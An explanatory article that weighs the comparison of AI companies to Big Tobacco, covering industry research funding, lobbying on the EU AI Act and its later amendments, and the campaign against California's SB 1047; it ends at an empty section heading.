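# The comparison of AI companies to Big Tobacco in fights over regulation, from the EU AI Act to California's SB 1047

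## The tobacco precedent and the charge of buying research

Campaigners, scientists and scholars who want stricter rules for artificial intelligence have often compared AI companies to Big Tobacco, the large cigarette companies. For more than forty years, cigarette makers denied that anyone had proved their product caused disease, which helped them delay regulation. Critics say that Big Tech (the largest technology companies) and Big AI (the largest AI developers) now follow the same "tobacco playbook" of funding research, lobbying and working through allied groups. The comparison has come up in the fights over the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive AI models. Critics apply it to quite different kinds of conduct, and the evidence differs for each.

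### What the cigarette companies did

On December 15, 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the survival of their industry, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its founder, John W. Hill, thought advertising could not restore confidence because everyone knows advertisers are self-interested. Science was seen as impartial. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, by the historian Allan Brandt (2007), describes how Hill's staff set out to take control of the science itself rather than attack individual researchers, and began by looking for scientists who already doubted the link to cancer.

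The companies then founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers. The signatories said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research into it. The US Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, written for a later racketeering case against the companies, calls this the "open question" position. Its strength was that the companies only had to keep asking for more research and never had to show that cigarettes were safe.

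The committee, which took the name Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, paid for real science. By 1986 it had awarded more than $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 published papers. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and company lawyers often decided what to fund. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) uses leaked company papers to trace the lawyers' part in choosing projects. Proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous had little chance of being funded, much less than those that might attribute lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds.

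Internal documents later showed how much the companies knew. In 1956 scientists at R.J. Reynolds isolated a compound in cigarette smoke that they described as "highly carcinogenic", and in 1962 a company report called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming". A 1970 Philip Morris memorandum stated the purpose of the Council's research: "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that cigarettes cause disease. In the best-known line, someone at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". The Department of Justice dates that document to 1967, while SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* dates it to 1969. Historians and public health scholars use the term "manufactured doubt" for deliberately making settled evidence of harm look uncertain to delay regulation.

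Outsiders could prove little of this until an anonymous source leaked Brown & Williamson's papers in the 1990s and lawsuits forced the release of many more. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. The tobacco precedent is therefore unusually well documented, and the documents record what the executives and their lawyers intended.

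### Four charges

Drawing on this history, critics accuse AI companies of four things: funding research to shape scholars' conclusions, lobbying to weaken laws, campaigning to defeat bills outright, and hiding dangers they know about. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) also lists research funding and political lobbying as separate tobacco industry tactics.

Each accusation needs its own evidence. A grant record can show who paid a professor, but not what a lobbyist asked for in Brussels. An amendment that a company drafted shows what the company wanted from a law, but not what its engineers believed about the risks. When a prominent academic opposes a bill, as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li did in a 2024 article on SB 1047, that alone does not show that anyone paid for the opposition. Concealment, which the physicist Max Tegmark raised in Seoul in 2024, is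 the hardest to establish because it depends on what people knew privately.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes the fullest case that technology companies buy influence over research. Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School first circulated the paper in 2020. Its title comes from Project Whitecoat, a Philip Morris scheme to recruit scientists who would speak against limits on secondhand smoke, and the grey hoodie refers to what computer scientists wear.

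The Abdallas found four purposes in the tobacco industry's academic funding and looked for a technology counterpart to each. One purpose was to make cigarette companies look socially responsible, and in one 1990 trial jurors saw a list of every university and medical school that had taken Council grants. The Abdallas compared this with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. The human rights group Access Now later resigned from the partnership, having found no sign that it changed how member companies behaved.

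Cigarette companies also wanted to influence what universities did. Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring a University of Toronto law conference after law students there helped bring charges against a retailer for selling cigarettes to a minor. For the technology industry, the Abdallas point to companies' involvement in conferences. Google had sponsored all three meetings of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, held by the time they wrote. From 2015 to 2019, every ethics workshop but one at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had an organizer with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. (The exception had four heads of AI from large banks.) These figures show that technology companies were involved in the conferences, but not that any company punished a university as Imperial Tobacco did.

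The remaining purposes were to influence which questions scientists ask and to find sympathetic academics the industry could use. For these, the Abdallas rely on a count of their own and on journalism, including a Reuters report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the 267 tenure-track research faculty in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. It searched their personal websites and CVs for links to fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A grant or award from any of these companies, at any time, counted as direct funding. A broader measure also included graduate fellowships and any past work for one of the companies, including consulting and internships. Faculty whose pages gave too little information were listed as "unknown" and excluded from the headline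 percentages.

| Faculty group | Direct company funding, among those with known funding | Any financial tie, among those with known history |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics, 2015–2020 (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The bottom row, which made the study famous, is based on 33 people. Another 16 ethics authors had unknown funding, and including them would put the 58 percent figure anywhere from 39 percent, if none had taken company money, to 71 percent, if all had. The row above matters as much, because faculty who worked on AI of any kind had direct company funding at the same rate as those who wrote about its ethics. The figures are therefore no evidence that companies singled out ethicists for grants. The Abdallas included the AI group to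 check whether the companies were simply interested in AI. The ethics authors differ from that group only on the broader measure, which counts a summer internship long ago the same as a large current grant.

A second count covered 17 commentary pieces on AI's social effects in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Ten had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies.

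None of this shows whether the money changed anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that it does. They write that they cannot prove an intent to influence academia and do not mean to question the integrity of individual researchers. They argue that a professor who needs grants will drift toward questions the funder likes, and that a student who spends years around a company's idea of ethics may come to share it, without anyone planning either result. That is plausible, and research on industry funding in other fields supports it. But tobacco scholars went further and compared the work itself. They found that industry-sponsored symposia on secondhand smoke were more skewed and of poorer quality than symposia without industry sponsors. The Grey Hoodie study has no such comparison between AI researchers who took company money and those who did not. The paper discloses that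 Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google, which counts as a tie on the broad measure but did not stop him from writing the paper.

Early readers objected that peer review already protects research from its funders. The Abdallas replied that medicine had peer review throughout the tobacco years and that nobody in public health regards it as sufficient. They said they chose tobacco because it offered a well-studied history to check against and because it provoked a "negative gut reaction" that made colleagues take conflicts of interest seriously. They called the analogy imperfect because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because the damage from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from lung cancer.

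Google has denied that policy influence drives its academic partnerships "in any way". A former employee of its policy and public relations department disputed this and described using a professor to influence policy. Google had earlier made an argument much like the Abdallas'. When a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, published a report in 2017 on academics who had received Google money, the company responded that its rival Oracle funded the group.

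### From the study to the public debate

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, did much to spread the study. In a July 2022 podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...*, he called it one of the most depressing papers he had read in years. He classed the problem it describes as regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. He also retold the paper's opening thought experiment, in which tobacco companies sponsor a public health conference and tobacco grantees speak on stage, but added that the speakers keep quiet about their funding, which is not in the original. He concluded that Big Tech was already following the playbook, because "they're funding the academics who might otherwise criticize them."

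That sentence implies a purpose, which the Abdallas had said they could not prove. Elsewhere in the interview, Tegmark came closer to their position. He said he had friends at these companies and faulted no individuals, and he argued that a corporation promotes people who already sincerely believe what it needs them to believe. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, made a more modest claim that barely depends on the tobacco comparison. He said that when one interest group pays for the forum and decides who speaks, the discussion may go wrong even if everyone means well. The Grey Hoodie figures support Wiblin's claim better than they support the accusation of a deliberate scheme.

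The journalist David Sirota wrote about the study in *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* after Tegmark sent it to him. The socialist magazine Jacobin also ran the article in May 2023, as *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook*. Sirota wrote that technology companies were "aping" the cigarette makers and that "58 percent of AI ethics faculty are looking to Big Tech for money". The wording of the 58 percent claim is the Abdallas' own, but Sirota left out that the figure meant 19 people out of 33 and that it covered grants received at any point in a career.

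Sirota also applied the study to a risk it did not measure. His article opens with the fear that AI could end human life, and he cites the paper as evidence that universities promote AI with little regard for catastrophe. The Abdallas had studied work on ethics and fairness, and the search terms for their journal count included "bias", "racist" and "disparity". He also quoted a more relevant Reuters report that Google had asked its scientists in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. That is direct evidence of a company shaping what researchers publish, although the researchers were its own employees.

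### Institutes, donors and the counter-charge

Companies also fund institutions outside the ordinary grant system. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly sponsored a $20 million program on fairness in AI, and Facebook announced $300 million for journalism projects. Industry provides about a third of the funding for the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that the institute has stayed largely quiet about ethical problems at the companies that support it, but concede that the funding may not be the reason.

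The argument also has some force against philanthropists who fear AI, because they pay for research too. By 2022 Tegmark had overseen $9 million in grants from Elon Musk, who later founded an AI company, for technical safety research, and another $25 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, for work on global catastrophic risks. If money can influence a field without anyone intending it, as the Abdallas argue, then it can do so when the donor is worried about extinction. Tegmark partly accepted this in the interview with Wiblin. He said that some major funders of AI safety had made their fortunes in Big Tech, and that it was no surprise if they preferred research on making machines obey their companies to advocacy for making companies answer to the public. The comparison to tobacco is weaker for a donor with no product to sell, who lacks the cigarette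 maker's motive of protecting sales, but there is still reason to ask who is paying.

### Kendall's testimony and Facebook's reply

One quotation that turns up repeatedly in this debate is about addictive product design. On September 24, 2020, Tim Kendall, Facebook's first director of monetization, told a House subcommittee that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook, working to make our offering addictive". He compared status updates, photo tagging and likes to the sugar and menthol that let smokers hold smoke in their lungs. He also compared Facebook's skill at delivering inflammatory posts to the right person with the ammonia that speeds nicotine to the brain. The full text of his statement, *Testimony of Tim Kendall*, does not mention lobbying or research funding. On the law, he objected that internet companies enjoy broad immunity for what their users post, whereas tobacco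 companies eventually had to answer for the harm they did.

Facebook rejected the tobacco comparison a year later, after the former employee Frances Haugen had publicly criticized the company. On October 10, 2021, Nick Clegg, its vice president of global affairs, told ABC that the analogy was "extremely misleading", as The Hill reported in *Facebook VP*. He said people used Facebook because it was useful, helped small businesses and brought them joy. On CNN he called the comparison "profoundly false", again arguing that people enjoy social media. The Irish Times article *Nick Clegg is no match for Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* called this defense unfortunate, since smokers also enjoy cigarettes. Kendall's attack and Clegg's defense both concerned a product, so neither is evidence about how technology companies treat scholars or legislators.

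## Lobbying to weaken the EU AI Act

The best record of how AI companies lobby legislators comes from Brussels. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act. The draft banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and left most other AI almost unregulated. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a final text with the Commission's help.

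There was heavy lobbying over whether developers of general-purpose AI, the models behind chatbots and many other products, should have binding duties of their own, and over whether a company could decide for itself if its system was high-risk.

### What companies and governments asked for

The original draft did not cover general-purpose models. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to them. In March 2023 the two lawmakers leading Parliament's work went further and proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of the campaign. The count comes from *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The report draws on meeting registers and on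 company papers that the group obtained through freedom of information requests.

Microsoft told the Commission that month that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". OpenAI had argued the same before it released ChatGPT. Under that approach, a bank that used a chatbot to assess loans would have had duties under the law, while the chatbot's developer would have had almost none. In June 2023 Parliament dropped the automatic high-risk label but kept separate duties for "foundation models". Their developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and makers of chatbots would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat.

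During the final negotiations, Meta sent governments a 134-page table that put its own wording for dozens of provisions next to the three institutions' versions. Google and Microsoft also sent position papers.

Under the Commission's draft, any system used in a listed area counted as high-risk. Uber called it "problematic" that this covered every AI system used in employment. Parliament then let companies notify the authorities that their system posed no significant harm. Microsoft asked for a lighter requirement, an internal assessment that officials could see on request. When the Commission proposed a compromise based on self-assessment, Parliament's lawyers objected that it "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously". More than a hundred civil society groups called it a loophole, but negotiators accepted the idea in October 2023.

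In November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had hopes for Mistral, a start-up only months old. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, handled Mistral's EU relations and had helped organize a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the law would damage Europe's competitiveness. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), an academic study, describes President Emmanuel Macron's "overt lobbying" for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

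Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* attributes the three governments' turnaround to Big Tech, though the group's own evidence is more mixed. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and a former head of Google had invested in the company. But Mistral also competed with the American firms, and the French government had its own reasons to want a French AI industry. Although the American companies gained from the French position, no document shows that they directed it.

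### What the December 2023 agreement contained

The EU AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with lighter ones for some open-source models. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice helps companies show that they comply, but the duties bind them whether or not they sign it. The Dutch research group SOMO, which studies multinational companies, is therefore mistaken when it writes in *Innovation or irrelevance* that the codes-of-conduct approach "prevailed" in December 2023.

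Set against the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory published, the result looks like this:

| What companies asked for | What the Act provided |
|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not models (Microsoft, OpenAI) | Refused |
| No special tier for the most advanced models (Google) | Refused |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | Mostly refused; developers publish a summary |
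| Transparency rules for images, audio and video only (Microsoft) or deepfakes only (Google) | Refused; chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| No mandatory role for independent experts (Microsoft) | Granted; developers may do the testing themselves |
| Exemption for models not on the market (Microsoft) | Largely granted |
| Self-assessment of high-risk status (several companies) | Granted, with conditions |

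Companies mostly failed to keep their models outside the law, but they mostly got their way on who would check them. They could assess a system themselves only if it played a minor role in a decision, such as performing a narrow procedural task, and never if it profiled people. As adopted, the Act also required them to document their reasoning and register the system.

### Delay and amendment

Lobbying continued after the Act became law in 2024. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code of practice, and more than a thousand people joined workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued that the largest developers had privileged access to the drafting. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, notes that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would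 not sign the code without significant changes.

In October 2025 the Commission was still denying that it planned to pause the law (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Three weeks later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as screening CVs, grading exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, it moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products.

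Some of the amendments strengthened the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new bans and a wider enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The office's full enforcement powers began on schedule on August 2, 2026, as ComplexDiscovery had expected. As of late 2026, the duties on general-purpose models that companies fought in 2023 are enforceable, but the high-risk rules from the original proposal do not yet apply.

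Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl see the omnibus as the industry's work. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers, and The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports a close match on seven of eight changes. Many of the examples concern data protection, which is covered by a separate proposal that had not passed when the AI amendments took effect. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves conclude that insurers did most to win the change on automated decisions. Similar wording shows that companies got a text they liked, but a government worried about growth could have reached the same text without them.

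### The tobacco rule and what copying it would mean

According to a Corporate Europe Observatory report, senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, and 84 of them, or 86 percent, were with companies and trade associations. Civil society groups had twelve and academics had one. The industry's share was lower in Parliament, at 185 of 277 meetings. Companies had far more access than their critics, but these counts do not show what the meetings changed. The report does not compare the AI Act with other laws that regulate business, so it is hard to tell how unusual 86 percent is.

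On this basis, Bram Vranken, a researcher and campaigner at the group, compared Big Tech to Big Tobacco. He said Big Tobacco "was eventually excluded from lobbying public health officials" and that Big Tech's lobbying for its private interests "must come to an end" when the public interest is at risk. He repeated the demand in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

The demand is based on Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with 183 parties as of March 2026. The article obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", as quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet the industry only as far as regulation strictly requires, make those meetings public, and refuse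 partnerships and voluntary agreements that nobody can enforce. These limits are a good deal weaker than the exclusion Vranken described, since cigarette companies may still state their case.

To copy the rule for AI, governments would first have to define the industry. The tobacco treaty names manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers. Companies that lobbied on the AI Act included Uber, Spotify and Snap as well as Google and Microsoft, and a rule for model developers alone would miss many of them. Governments would also have to decide which officials the rule covered. The tobacco guidelines cover everyone who works on tobacco control, including tax officials, according to ASH's *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3 Toolkit*. An equivalent rule for AI would cover ministries that buy the technology for hospitals, police forces and armies. Voluntary schemes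 such as the AI Pact, which the Commission announced with Google in 2023, would probably have to end.

The rule's premise is harder to apply to AI. The guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health, because tobacco is addictive and deadly and the treaty aims to reduce its use. The AI Act's stated purpose includes promoting the use of trustworthy AI, and a government that wants people to use more of a product can hardly treat its makers as opponents by definition. It can still borrow from the disclosure rules, conflict-of-interest clauses and penalties that countries already use, which the tobacco control organization GGTC (2025) has collected. Most of these would make sense for AI lobbying even if AI did far more good than harm.

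### What the spending figures measure

The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The total covers 733 companies and associations in the EU's lobbying register, as TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025) reports. The ten largest spenders include Telefónica, Samsung and Qualcomm. SOMO estimates that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, a figure that excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

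Neither figure covers AI lobbying alone, because companies declare one budget for all their EU lobbying, including on competition, online content and privacy. AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), but nobody has estimated how much companies spent on it.

A June 2026 count by the same two groups put lobbying spending by large technology companies at €73 million, compared with €66.7 million for banking and €52 million for energy, according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending*. The count includes only organizations that declare at least €1 million a year, so the lower figure does not mean spending fell from €151 million.

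Margarida Silva, a researcher at SOMO, told the news agency AFP that AI firms use the same playbook as the oil and tobacco industries, with one major difference: "They're just the wealthiest companies in the world" (TechCentral.ie, *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, 2026). SOMO's *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook* adds that technology companies own the channels through which people hear about a law, and cites Meta's decision to block news in Australia in 2021. Cigarette makers owned no comparable channels. Both points concern how much power the companies have, but neither shows whether they lobby honestly.

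### A study of 100 news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon listed 27 "mechanisms" of regulatory capture, including lobbying, hiring former officials and funding research. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

The most common types of conduct included disregarding existing laws, in 17 articles, and misinterpreting them, in 14. Among the arguments used to justify the conduct, "regulation stifles innovation" came up in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

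The University of Edinburgh announced in *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that AI companies use "similar techniques to Big Tobacco", and Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'* (2026) reported it similarly. The study's counts cannot establish that similarity, because the researchers built their list of techniques partly from earlier work on tobacco, oil and drug companies. Whatever they found in the articles was therefore likely to resemble the conduct of those industries. They coded no articles about other groups that lobby and complain of red tape, such as carmakers or farmers. Several categories are also broad enough to include ordinary politics. A company that publicly calls a rule unfair is coded as "playing victim", and a minister who repeats an industry argument and ignores others also counts as an instance.

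The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Seventy-five came from Reuters coverage around the AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Two people read each article separately. In 35 of the 100 articles, they initially identified no mechanism in common, but they later resolved their differences through discussion.

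Birhane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a law. That fits poorly with their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. The list is useful to anyone who wants to know what to look for, and a version that compared several industries could test the tobacco claim properly.

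### How companies and their allies answer

No company appears to have answered the tobacco comparison directly in the dispute over the AI Act. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the January 2026 allegations about the omnibus, but none did, and the trade association CCIA declined to comment. *SOMO alleges that Big Tech is distorting democracy and dismantling safeguards* (Silva and Norigami, 2026) reports that none of the Big Tech companies replied to SOMO's playbook series either.

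Groups funded by the companies replied to SOMO. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, called the suggestion that funding drives its conclusions "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said it had criticized its funders. SOMO answered that each group may well believe what it writes, but that companies fund the groups whose views suit them. Tegmark had made nearly the same argument about academics.

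Opponents of the law mainly argue that it would make Europe less competitive. The 150 companies warned of a "critical productivity gap" with the United States, and Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, said Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI at home. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, cited the AI Act as an example of over-regulation in a 2024 report for the Commission. The estimate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years deserves suspicion, because it came from the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the same industry-funded foundation. The concern about competitiveness is still legitimate, and it differs from the tobacco industry's main defense, which was to dispute that cigarettes caused disease. The objection that a rule costs too much is a claim about policy, which legislators can weigh against the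 rule's benefits.

Companies also argue that lawmakers need their expertise, and on technical matters they often do. OpenAI's meetings with members of Parliament regularly included a demonstration of ChatGPT. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) urges caution about regulating at all, because the industry knows more than lawmakers and cares more about the details, so rules will tend to shift in its favor. The self-assessment clause fits that prediction, but the binding duties on models do not. The need for expertise is a good argument for hearing from companies, and even the tobacco guidelines allow the meetings that regulators need, but it is a poor argument against publishing what companies ask for.

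## Opposition to SB 1047 and later American bills

Many AI companies tried to defeat California's SB 1047 in 2024, whereas most had tried to change the EU AI Act, which they expected to pass. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 that February. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### What the bill required

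SB 1047 covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for the most powerful models. It also covered versions of those models that a company had fine-tuned (trained further) at a cost of at least $10 million.

SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol to reduce the risk of "critical harm", as the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) explained in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included mass casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down models they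 controlled and, eventually, to hire outside auditors. The bill would have protected employees who reported violations.

Wiener made his largest changes to the bill on August 15. He acted on industry advice, according to a legal summary by Bustamante, and removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The amendments changed the standard for developers in preventing critical harm from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". They also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16, and the Senate then approved it 30 to 9.

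Some early admirers thought Wiener had conceded too much. A group that works on AI transparency wrote in Tech Policy Press that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog".

### The campaign and the veto

Trade groups were the first to oppose SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations among the opponents of an early version. By the summer, TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, opposed the bill, as did the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back. Google and Meta also opposed it in their own names. Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. OpenAI, which according to KQED hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, took no public position until mid-August.

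The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in nearly 100 AI companies, fought the bill hardest. Wiener wrote to the firm on July 1 to dispute its public claims, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 with a long legal letter. The firm argued that the bill was vague, would burden start-ups and open-source developers, and violated the US Constitution by interfering with commerce between states.

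That month the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch will devastate the open-source community". The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's billion-dollar AI start-up and that the article did not mention the investment. Fortune's readers had good reason to want to know about it. But investing in a company is quite different from Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris recruited scientists to argue its case. No public evidence shows that Andreessen Horowitz requested or paid for Li's article.

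Members of Congress wrote to Wiener as well. Zoe Lofgren, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, called the bill premature. Lovely noted that Lofgren had accepted hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. OpenAI then told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government, and suggested that companies would leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the claim about companies leaving a "tired argument", since the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that had formally opposed the bill by the end.

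In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them, and he wanted rules aimed at high-risk uses. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He complained that the bill ignored smaller models, nearly the opposite of the start-up investors' complaint that it reached too many companies. The lobbying may well have influenced him, but the legislature had passed the bill by wide margins despite the same lobbying.

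### Which objections were sound

Several popular claims about the bill were wrong, and amendments overtook others.

| Claim | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| Developers must certify that a model cannot cause harm (Andreessen Horowitz) | Wrong. The early text said "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty |
| Founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes | Misleading, since perjury must be willful. The August amendments removed the penalty |
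| Developers must adhere to federal guidance that does not exist yet (members of Congress) | Wrong. They had to "consider" guidance and industry practice |
| The kill switch would reach open-source models (Li) | Wrong. Developers had to be able to shut down only models they controlled |
| Fine-tuned models count regardless of cost (Andreessen Horowitz) | Right when written. The August amendments added the $10 million floor |

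A stronger argument about open-source models than Li's was that a developer loses control of a model once anyone can download it, yet the bill required the developer to take reasonable care that modified copies, like the original, did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lessig answered that misuse by someone else would not by itself make the developer liable. That is true, but a court could still have asked whether publishing the model was careless, and a cautious company might have stopped publishing. Lessig thought no industry should be free to release products that carry an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. People disagree about how many open models are worth giving up for that principle, and the text of the bill does not settle the question.

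The argument that the bill would burden start-ups was weaker. Andreessen Horowitz cited companies that had raised more than $100 million from investors as evidence that start-ups would cross the bill's $100 million threshold, but the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not to money raised. The firm had a stronger point that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so more developers would reach the computing threshold. The cost threshold would still have protected the smaller ones. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047* that anyone who could afford a $100 million training run could "fill out some paperwork and run a few tests".

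Lofgren objected that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy". Andreessen Horowitz added that auditors had no standard measures of safety to use. Both statements were accurate. Lessig replied that the bill was meant to prevent harms nobody had yet seen, and that the companies said their models might soon pose such risks. The companies had also promised governments to test for those risks. The immaturity of the science is a better reason to leave the details of a safety protocol open, as the bill did, than to require no protocol.

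That openness led critics to call the bill vague. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard in American negligence law, but courts have had decades to work out what it requires in older industries. AI developers would have had to learn its meaning gradually, through lawsuits. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that under the draft it read, lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making their filings useless. A more exact rule would have avoided this problem but would soon have been out of date.

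OpenAI and TechNet had a reasonable case for federal rules. People use the same model in every state, and federal agencies know more about weapons and foreign threats than California's government does. Wiener also said he would prefer "one strong federal law" but did not expect one soon. In July 2026 Congress was still drafting its first national AI law and was unlikely to finish that year, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). A coalition letter to Newsom, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), objected to any regulation of model development, much as Microsoft had in Brussels. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court ruled on Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument.

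### A divided industry

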